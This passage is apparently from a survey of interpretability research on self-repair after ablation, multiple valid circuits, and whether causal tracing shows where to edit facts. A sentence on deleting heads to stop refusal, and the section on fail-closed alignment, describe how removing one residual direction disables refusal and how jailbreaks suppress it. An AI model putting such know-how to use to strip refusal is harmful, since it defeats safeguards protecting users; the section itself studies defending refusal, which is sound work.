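In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn, replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, the opposite of what they had expected.

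The later layers' outputs showed that they could compensate for an ablated layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than in the intact model, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when Heracles cut one off.

A second response came from the late MLP layers. In the intact model, many of these layers lower the leading answer's logit after earlier layers have raised it, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, the MLP layers lowered its logit less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

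Attention layers did more of the compensating when early layers were ablated, but when layer 23 was ablated, almost all of it came from the MLP layers. Compensation was also most regular at layer 23, where the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation. So in the clearest case, the compensation came mostly from later layers suppressing the answer less after the ablation had weakened it, and hardly anything took over the missing layer's work.

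The formula for self-repair treats these two responses alike, although they imply very different things about the ablated component. For example, a head might add 1 to the answer's logit, while a later component either cancels 0.7 of this or stays inactive as a backup.

| Contribution to the answer's logit | With erasure | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Head, intact model | +1 | +1 |
| Later component, intact model | −0.7 | 0 |
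| Sum, intact model | 0.3 | 1 |
| Later component, head ablated | 0 | +0.7 |
| Sum, head ablated | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fall in the logit | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If there is a backup, the ablation understates the head's contribution, since the head supplied the whole logit of 1. In the erasure case, the head's net contribution to the answer was only 0.3, which the ablation measures correctly. The direct effect overstates that contribution because it ignores the component that cancels most of the head's output.

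### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs outside narrow tasks and with smaller ablations. They ablated single attention heads in GPT-2 small and medium, Llama-7B, and several models from Pythia, an open family built for research. They used text from The Pile, the general collection on which the Pythia models were trained, with a million tokens for most models. Each head has a sizeable direct effect on few tokens, so they measured its repair on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

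Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair. On average the repair was incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the logit of the correct token by a small but noticeable amount. The repair also varied widely across tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the effect on a token poorly predicted how much the logit would fall. Ablating single heads thus gave messy results too, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that earlier results were messy because ablating a whole layer is so drastic. One therefore cannot apply the 70% figure from the Chinchilla model to a head in another model, or even to the same model on other text.

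### Repair by normalization alone

Some of this repair happens without any other head or neuron compensating. Suppose the final residual stream has 8 units along the answer's direction, 2 of them from one head, and 8 units perpendicular to that direction. The stream's length is $\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2} = 11.31$, and if the model divides by length, the answer's score is 8/11.31 = 0.707. The head's direct effect is 2/11.31 = 0.177, so one would expect removing the head to lower the score by 0.177.

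But removing the head also shortens the stream. Its new length is $\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$, so the score is 6/10 = 0.600. The score falls by 0.107 instead of the expected 0.177, about 40% less, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head with nothing but normalization after it. With $S$ and $S'$ as the normalization factors before and after ablation,

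$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

In the example, the first term is 0.131 × 0.707 = 0.093, and the second is 1.131 × (−0.177) = −0.200. The shorter stream slightly amplifies the loss of the head, but it amplifies everything that remains by more. Small changes in length can matter in real models, where one token may lead another by 10 logits. Shortening the stream by 2% adds about 0.2 to that lead, while the direct effect of an important head is often only a little over 1. But rescaling multiplies every token's score by the same factor, so it can raise the score of an answer that is still ahead but cannot return an answer to first place.

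Whether the stream shrinks depends on what the head wrote and what replaces it. A head that writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream adds to its length, and an unrelated replacement usually does not. In one Pythia-160M head that showed the effect well, the normalization factor fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resampled ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalization factor at its original value.

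They estimate that normalization repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. Elsewhere, the paper describes this figure as a share of the total repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the total repair is 0.6, normalization repairing 0.3 accounts for 30% of the effect but half of the repair. They limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100% so that extreme values wouldn't dominate the average. They acknowledge that the figure could therefore partly reflect normalization repairing the whole effect or more on 30% of tokens. The estimate suggests that normalization matters for repair, but the size of its contribution is uncertain.

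Gradient-based attribution has the same problem, because the gradient includes the rescaling. In the example, multiplying the gradient by the head's 2 units gives an estimated loss of 0.088. This is half the direct effect and less than the loss from actually ablating the head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proposes treating the normalization factor as a constant when computing the gradient, which gives 0.177 here.

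### Neurons that stop erasing

The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda describe is a finer-grained version of MLP erasure. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, looked for the neuron that contributed most to the repair. That neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact run and a less negative one after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure because removing the head also removes some of the erasure its output had caused.

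A few neurons often produced much of the repair. When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for anti-erasure comparable to the 30% for normalization. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed by small amounts, in both directions, and many of these changes cancelled out. The contributions of the strongest repairing neurons can therefore add up to more than the total repair, and any percentage would depend heavily on how many neurons one counted.

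### Correction in newer models

Much of this cancelling appears to happen even when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of successive layers in intact models on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before it. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where 0 means the outputs are unrelated and −1 means they point in exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

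To check that the later layer was responding to the earlier one, researchers scaled the earlier layer's output up and down in the later layer's input. The later layer's opposition grew stronger when they doubled that output and weaker when they reduced it, roughly in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the later layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. This would look like repair in an ablation experiment. However, the correction was absent from GPT-2, where self-repair was first found, so it can't fully explain self-repair.

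Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was there before the ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied the neurons' signal by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a core neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value on the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between. They then measured the contribution $E$ of later parts $r$, mostly neurons, to the verdict, and found that it was close to a straight line,

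$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

For one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\text{own}_r$ is −0.015 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.032, so its contribution is −0.047 in the intact model, −0.015 at the halfway point and +0.017 when the core signal is fully reversed. The contribution changes steadily, whereas a backup that switches on would keep the same contribution until the core signal became weak enough. With only the first and last values, the neuron could be mistaken for such a backup. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, with 52 opposing the core and 16 reinforcing it.

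This may also help explain why repair is so noisy. A standard ablation replaces a neuron's value without regard to its usual range on that prompt, so the same procedure can weaken the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another. Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation is too strong, because they used one task and chose later parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, but they swapped values instead of deleting them, which need not shorten the stream. They say that the check does not carry over to deletion, so it does not contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found.

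Their account also allows for components that do almost nothing until another part fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for these by measuring the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known part of the circuit. They then rank heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranked a known backup name-mover head above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. After removing the name movers, they also held the top-ranked heads at their original outputs, and the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply. This is direct evidence that those heads were doing the repair.

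The model's response depended on which heads were removed. Ablating other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block computed and not on the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues also tried their method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, and in all of them it filled the gaps in a circuit better than adding the same number of random heads. Beating random heads is a weak test, so this result supports the existence of backups in these models but does not show how much they compensate.

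### Learned function or by-product

It is unclear why models learn to repair themselves, since nobody ablates their components in ordinary use and a mechanism for surviving ablation would seem to waste parameters. Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may contribute in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues offer a looser version of this idea, that training occasionally breaks components by accident and so favours networks that keep working when this happens. They call this conjecture and did not test it.

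The iterative inference hypothesis explains repair without assuming a mechanism that protects against damage. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream carries a draft of the final prediction, and each layer tends to reduce the draft's remaining error. If a head that normally copies a name is missing, the stream still contains the information that a name is needed, and a later head that can supply one does so. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as support for the hypothesis. But if the hypothesis is to explain self-repair, it also needs other evidence.

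Rushing and Nanda found some evidence for the hypothesis that a head does less when the residual stream indicates that its job is already done. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read, the backups started copying names, so both groups seem to respond to the same signal. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium whose direct effect shrank when they added its own output to its input, as the hypothesis predicts if that output indicates that the job is done. But they observed informally that induction heads, which continue patterns seen earlier in the text, don't seem to be repaired. Elaborate multi-step circuits are also unlikely to exist in several copies at different depths. The hypothesis probably describes only some heads.

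There is better evidence on whether models learn these responses than on why they learn them. In OLMo 7B, the correction between neighbouring layers was absent 5% of the way through training, had appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger. It is therefore learned, unlike normalization, which is part of the architecture. The correction operates on nearly every token of ordinary text, so it presumably has some use there. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, but they have not tested this. Repair by normalization is certainly a by-product, and repair by reduced erasure probably is too. Heads that are nearly inactive until others fail are the strongest candidates for a learned backup function, but even these may have other functions on other text.

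### Reading a small ablation effect

A small ablation effect is good evidence that removing the component has little total effect. Someone who wants to stop a model from refusing by deleting six heads needs to know this total effect, which includes any repair, and the direct effect is of little use. The result applies only to the prompts and type of ablation tested, because both change how much repair occurs.

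A small fall in the logit after ablation is weak evidence that the component does nothing in the intact model. The component may be irrelevant, or it may have a direct effect that a backup replaced. To check, one can hold the normalization factor and all later components at their original values and ablate again. If the logit now falls much further, something downstream was compensating. This test doesn't distinguish a backup from erasure, because the logit falls by 1 in both columns of the earlier table. To tell them apart, one also has to look at the later component's contribution in the intact model, which is 0 for a backup and −0.7 for an eraser.

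Rushing and Nanda think that partial repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, which only has to sort components into important and unimportant. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head with 100 times the effect needed for inclusion would still have 30 times the needed effect after 70% repair. A head with twice the needed effect would fall to 0.6 times that threshold, and the search would leave it out.

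## Why one behaviour can have many valid circuits

When an output requires component S and at least one of components A and B, the circuit {S, A} passes the standard tests of sufficiency and necessity, and so does {S, B}. A researcher who finds {S, A} therefore has no grounds for saying that the model uses it rather than {S, B}. This problem, in which several structurally different circuits meet the same criteria for the same behaviour, is called non-uniqueness. It casts doubt on the idea that there is one correct circuit to find, so it is harder to deal with than an incomplete circuit, which researchers can repair by adding the missing parts.

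### Why searches disagree

Two searches can return different circuits because the model contains parallel pathways and each search found a different one. The circuits can also differ because the search is noisy. Many edges have effects close to the cutoff, so a small change in the sample of prompts changes which ones are kept. Finally, the task may mix subtasks that use different parts of the model, in which case the circuit depends on how many prompts come from each subtask.

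These causes often occur together. When two edges are redundant, a search that removes edges one at a time keeps only one of them, and the order of testing determines which. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* using ACDC, an automated method that works backwards through the graph and removes each edge whose ablation barely changes the output. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, they changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges and chose the right name about 91% of the time. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

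Different experiments are needed to separate these causes. Repeating the search on new prompts of the same kind measures the noise, and searching each kind of prompt separately reveals mixed subtasks. Ablating the two circuits in the intact model, first separately and then together, tests for parallel pathways.

### Phantom specialization

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt consisted of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, after which the model had to repeat the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in The Pile and matched the bands for word length. For a fifth, control condition, they sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,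 which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits varied with word frequency, but they also varied widely between runs on the same frequency band. In the four larger models, rare words needed larger circuits than common ones (3.2% of the edges against 2.5% in the largest model). Circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands, where overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two circuits. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. This difference is statistically reliable but small, and two runs on the same band disagreed, on average, about more than 60% of the edges that either run found.

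To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the core of edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found for only one of them. If the edges found only for rare words were specific to rare words, they should have helped little with common ones. In the largest model, such edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

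The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. They call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look as though they serve different inputs but carry out the same computation.

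The same result would have appeared if the test could not detect real specialization. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup relied on MLP blocks. The edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, so the test can detect specialization when it exists.

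The main result is strong for this task, and a smaller test on subject–verb agreement mostly agreed with it. However, edges helped their own band slightly more in all five models. The researchers suspect that their ablation method caused this, because the advantage disappeared with zero ablation. But in the three largest models, zero ablation left almost no accuracy to compare, so the disappearance there is weak evidence.

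Noise clearly accounts for much of the variation. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs on the same band, even though each circuit worked about as well on another run's prompts as on its own. It is unclear whether the model also contains separate pathways. The researchers say that their results are consistent with separate pathways but equally consistent with a single mechanism that has many sufficient subsets, and that only ablating several circuits could distinguish between these explanations.

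A common way of scoring circuits hides these differences because it keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, this scoring method raised the accuracy of the core shared by all conditions by 85 percentage points.

### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for different circuits for the same task. Their method gives each of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small a switch and adjusts all the switches together to keep accuracy high and the number of active edges low. Edges that are switched off contribute zero, so the circuit has to work without the rest of the model. The method also favours circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

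| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11%. Chen and colleagues also repeated the search on the John-and-Mary task until they had 20 circuits. The average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 of the 7,382 edges found in any of these circuits were in all 20.

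The model without circuit A still has more than 90% of circuit B's edges, yet it does no better than guessing between the two names. If B were a separate pathway, it should have preserved the behaviour. Either the 96 shared edges include something essential, like S in the example, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off. This casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' conclusion that these circuits are all present and active in normal operation, unlike backups that become active only after a failure.

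A search across 32,000 switches may also assemble a set of edges that solves the task in a way the intact model never does. The risk is greatest when the target is easy to meet, and here a circuit only had to rank one name above another. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, a related method, to optimize for the right name alone, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6%. When they required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every word, the lowest overlap was 34%. This is some evidence that part of the non-uniqueness comes from optimizing circuits to reproduce too little of the model's output.

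They also prove that low-overlap circuits must exist under certain assumptions. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, and that the full model's answer leads every alternative by at least $\gamma$. A circuit whose logits are all within $\delta$ of the model's gives the same answer whenever

$$\gamma - 2\delta > 0 ,$$

because at worst the leading logit falls by $\delta$ and a rival rises by $\delta$. If the lead is 3, each logit can be off by anything less than 1.5. The number of possible circuits doubles with every edge, while their logits stay within a limited range, so some very different sets of edges must produce nearly the same logits.

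The proof leaves out normalization and assumes the model is linear on the prompts in question, but real models are not linear. It also covers only the logits, and two sets of edges can add up to nearly the same logits without sharing any intermediate step.

### The three-edge circuit

The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits might be the core of the mechanism, and the rest might be optional. On their own, the 11 edges scored over 90%. Chen and colleagues searched them exhaustively for the smallest subset that still worked and found three edges that scored 86.7%. These connect the input to the first MLP block, that block to a single attention head in the second-to-last layer, and that head to the output.

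The chain is an odd explanation. Its head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the score of the correct name in the intact model. The chain also includes only the input that determines what the head writes, not the inputs that determine which words it attends to, so the head probably attends about equally to every word. Since it lowers the scores of the names it attends to, it would lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, about twice as much as that of "Mary", leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this is right, the three edges solve the task with a shortcut that appears only when the rest of the model is switched off.

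The three edges nevertheless seemed necessary. Removing them from the circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that could not use them found no circuit above 80%. In the full model, removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. The drop from removing the last two is surprising, because once the head can no longer write to the output, cutting its input can affect the answer only through the MLP block in its own layer and the final layer.

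Chen and colleagues then split the task into its two templates. In one, the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary … John gave"), and in the other it comes second ("Mary and John … John gave"). They searched each template separately, excluding the three edges. This time they found circuits for both that they describe as sparse and highly functional, with less than 3.5% of the edges. Removing these circuits left the model at 48.0% on the first template and 49.2% on the second. They conclude that no edge belongs to every valid circuit.

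Splitting the task by template makes it easier, even though the task also appears to mix subtasks. Within one template the right name is always in the same place, so a circuit can copy the name from that place without checking which name is repeated. Mixing the templates rules this out. Running each circuit on the other template would show whether it relies on position, because a circuit that did would choose the wrong name. Without that test, the result shows only that the three edges are unnecessary for each half of the task, and leaves open whether the full task needs them.

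### Different circuits, same algorithm

One can object that having many valid circuits doesn't matter for explanation. The same program can run on two computers with different wiring, and two circuits might likewise carry out the same steps with different edges. If both circuits find the repeated name, discard it and output the other name, then that account of the model still holds.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports the objection for its copying task. Researchers already knew how transformers copy: one kind of attention head records which word came before each word, and another uses this record to find what followed the current word last time. The core shared by all five conditions contained between 85% and 100% of this mechanism. The edges that varied came mostly from heads that spread their attention widely or attended to the start of the prompt.

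*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a test for whether two models share an algorithm, without needing to specify the algorithm. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. Two models count as similar if a linear transformation maps the internal states of one closely onto those of the other. If a model's variants are no more similar to it than to the other model, the two models probably share an algorithm. The test gives a score between 0 and 1.

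They checked it on 600 small transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and others count duplicates. The score averaged 0.43 between models that sort in different ways, and 0.01 between those models and models that count. On the John-and-Mary task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Two models can thus give the same answers using different algorithms, so equal accuracy is not evidence that they share one.

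The test compares whole models. Applying it unchanged to two circuits in one model would be risky because it assumes that components outside a circuit are irrelevant to the algorithm, and those components may include the other circuit. A circuit may also fit more than one algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarizes work by Méloux and colleagues, who listed every valid explanation of some small networks and found circuits that fitted several algorithms equally well.

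Two tests would better show whether two circuits use the same algorithm. The first is to run them on prompts where the candidate algorithms predict different behaviour, such as prompts that repeat both names equally often. A circuit that counts names would have no basis for choosing between them, while one that copies by position would behave as before. The second is to swap an intermediate value. If both circuits compute which name is repeated, replacing that value with its opposite should flip the answer in both. A circuit that never computes it would have no such value to swap.

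Even where the objection succeeds, it defends only the explanation. Predicting what happens when a component fails, or choosing which weights to edit, still requires knowing which edges the model relies on.

### Training a behaviour into fewer edges

Further training can change the number of circuits available for a behaviour. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains a model in rounds until a chosen behaviour needs far fewer edges.

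1. Rank the open edges with EAP-IG.
2. Close the weakest 30%.
3. Train a small set of added weights so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output probabilities.
4. Keep the result if task accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, has risen by at most 5%. Otherwise, go back and try a smaller cut.

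The final circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges across four behaviours and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of 32 cases, they were smaller than the circuits EAP-IG found in the original models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same procedure without training produced circuits 7.4 times as large, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. Training on one behaviour did not shrink the circuits for the other three.

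A circuit with 13 edges has only 8,192 subsets, so Senthil Kumar could test every subset of the 19 circuits that had 13 edges or fewer. Eleven were exactly minimal, meaning that no smaller subset stayed within the accuracy limit. Seven had one to three more edges than they needed, and the last had 12 edges when 3 were enough. These results do not show that a minimal circuit is unique, because the tests covered only subsets of the circuits that the search returned and would miss a different three-edge circuit elsewhere in the model. The tests also do not check completeness, which would require comparing each damaged circuit with the model under the same damage.

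It is less clear that such a circuit describes the original model, although it gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. In 10 of the 11 cases that Senthil Kumar could compare, it also predicted the original's mistakes better than an equally small circuit found without training. The much larger circuits found in the original models typically contained all of its edges, so those edges were already important before training.

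On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, though, the condensed circuit follows the published algorithm more closely than the original model does. When Senthil Kumar swapped the signal that marks which name is repeated, the answer flipped as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit and 64.5% in the original. Presumably the original has other routes that partly counteract the swap, and the training cut them off. The condensed circuit also dropped three of the eight backup name movers. It therefore predicts the original model's answers well, but not how the original responds to damage.

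### Training a behaviour into more pathways

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, have the opposite aim for refusal. They want it to be fail-closed, meaning that the model still refuses when any one of its refusal pathways fails. In four models, they found that removing a single direction from the residual stream disabled refusal. All six kinds of jailbreak they tested (prompts written to get around refusal) reduced activity along that direction, by up to 83%.

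Their method repeats the same cycle several times. It finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, removes it together with every direction found earlier, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests in that condition. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the removed directions, each internal state $h$ becomes

$$h - QQ^{\top}h .$$

For example, if the removed directions span the first two coordinates, the state (3, 4, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5). The model can then learn to refuse only by using the remaining directions. A second part of the training objective keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

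The six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against the trained models, a reduction of 90–97% compared with the untrained ones. The trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests. These figures alone do not establish redundancy, since a model with a single refusal pathway that jailbreaks could not reach would do just as well. The training objective doesn't guarantee redundancy either, because each cycle rewards refusal only with all the earlier directions removed and so doesn't require the earlier pathways to keep working. However, Coalson and Hong report from separate analyses that the trained models had several directions that each caused refusal independently.

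Llama-2-7B-chat kept refusing after researchers removed the six heads that could induce refusal. Refusal could still depend entirely on a single direction, because many heads can write to the same direction. Whether refusal counts as redundant therefore depends on whether researchers remove heads or directions.

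## Where a behaviour is computed and where it can be changed

If a model has several ways of producing a behaviour, finding one of them does not settle where to edit. Researchers who edit facts in language models nevertheless often choose the place by tracing, on the following reasoning:

1. Restoring a model's activity at some site restores a fact that the model had lost.
2. So the model stores the fact at that site.
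3. Stored information is best changed where it is stored.
4. So tracing shows where to edit.

The first line is a measurement. The second and third are assumptions, and both have turned out to be much weaker than they look.

### Causal tracing, ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model recalls facts. It is a form of denoising in which the corrupted run has random noise added to the token vectors of the subject. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the example of "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model completes with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. With noise on "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. The researcher then copies the clean outputs of a few neighbouring layers, at one token, into the noised run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that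 comes back:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}} .$$

If the patch raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47, the tracing effect is 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51. Averaged over many facts, the effects were largest in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues designed two editing methods to change the weights in those layers.

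The first, ROME, treats an MLP block as a memory. One matrix turns the block's input into a vector $k$, the key, and a second matrix $W$ turns the key into the block's output. To replace a fact, ROME looks for an output $v^*$ that would make the model give the new answer, and then changes the second matrix to

$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)\,u^{\top}, \qquad u^{\top}k = 1 .$$

Multiplying out gives $W'k = v^*$, so the subject's key now produces the new output. The output for a different key $k'$ is unchanged if $u^{\top}k' = 0$, and ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose a $u$ that changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible. The second method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

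Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to pick the MEMIT layers for six model configurations. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B based on a trace, although it also compares eight candidate layer ranges by editing each one.

### Tracing effect and edit success

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had used averages over many facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that supplies a false replacement for each true answer. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at a given layer and then used ROME to insert the false answer at the same layer. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible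 rise.

Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4–9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit this model. Some appeared in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20. Edits with ROME at layer 6 still had an average rewrite score of 99%. Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing that layer was −0.13, and it was close to zero at most other layers.

| What predicts the rewrite score | Share of variance explained |
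|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the failure at the last layer.

The better evidence comes from Hase and colleagues' attempts to rescue the link. They added MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and they changed the goal of the edit in four ways:

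- *Tracing reversal* makes the model give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noised.
- *Fact erasure* lowers the probability of the true answer.
- *Fact amplification* raises the probability of the true answer.
- *Fact forcing* raises the probability of the true answer while the subject is noised, which is the same input and the same aim as in tracing.

Across these conditions the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest for the fact-forcing task, which has little practical use, and even there always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

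The choice of layer matters, but the best layer seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. In most cases the single layer was nearly as good. The gap was widest on the WikiBio dataset, where edits in GPT-2 XL succeeded 89% of the time at each fact's best layer, 83% at the best single layer and 69% at the layer chosen by causal tracing. The corresponding rates for Gemma 3 12B were 93%, 85% and 68%.

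Tracing sometimes predicts where edits will succeed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across groups of layers, the correlation between tracing and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Attribution and ablation pointed to the same layers as tracing in both models, so a faulty trace does not explain the low figure. Instead, edits in Dream kept working in layers where the trace had faded. Both correlations are between averages, so a trace that finds the right region for facts in general may still fail to tell one fact from another.

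The second line of the argument, which infers that a fact is stored where patching restores it, also has problems. Causal tracing patches activations, so it finds where the model carries a fact during a run. The weights that supplied the fact may be earlier in the model, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example. The traced site also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 with different wordings. The model might retrieve the same fact by a different route for each wording, but then there is no single answer to which layer stores it.

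Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is useless. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when the edit uses that token rather than another.

### Editing when the storage site is known

When a trace fails to predict where to edit, the trace may be inaccurate. Testing the third line of the argument (that information is best changed where it is stored) therefore requires knowing where the information is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, point out that an attribution method cannot establish this, because scoring a second method against it would only measure how well the two agree. The alternative is to choose the weights in advance and train the information into them.

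In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this for unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. They used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and tried to remove a tenth of them from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They worked with the value vectors of the MLP blocks, which each block combines in a weighted sum to form its output.

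1. Train the whole model on the nine-tenths of the questions it should keep.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random, and train the remaining questions into those vectors only.
3. Unlearn these questions by updating only the same vectors.
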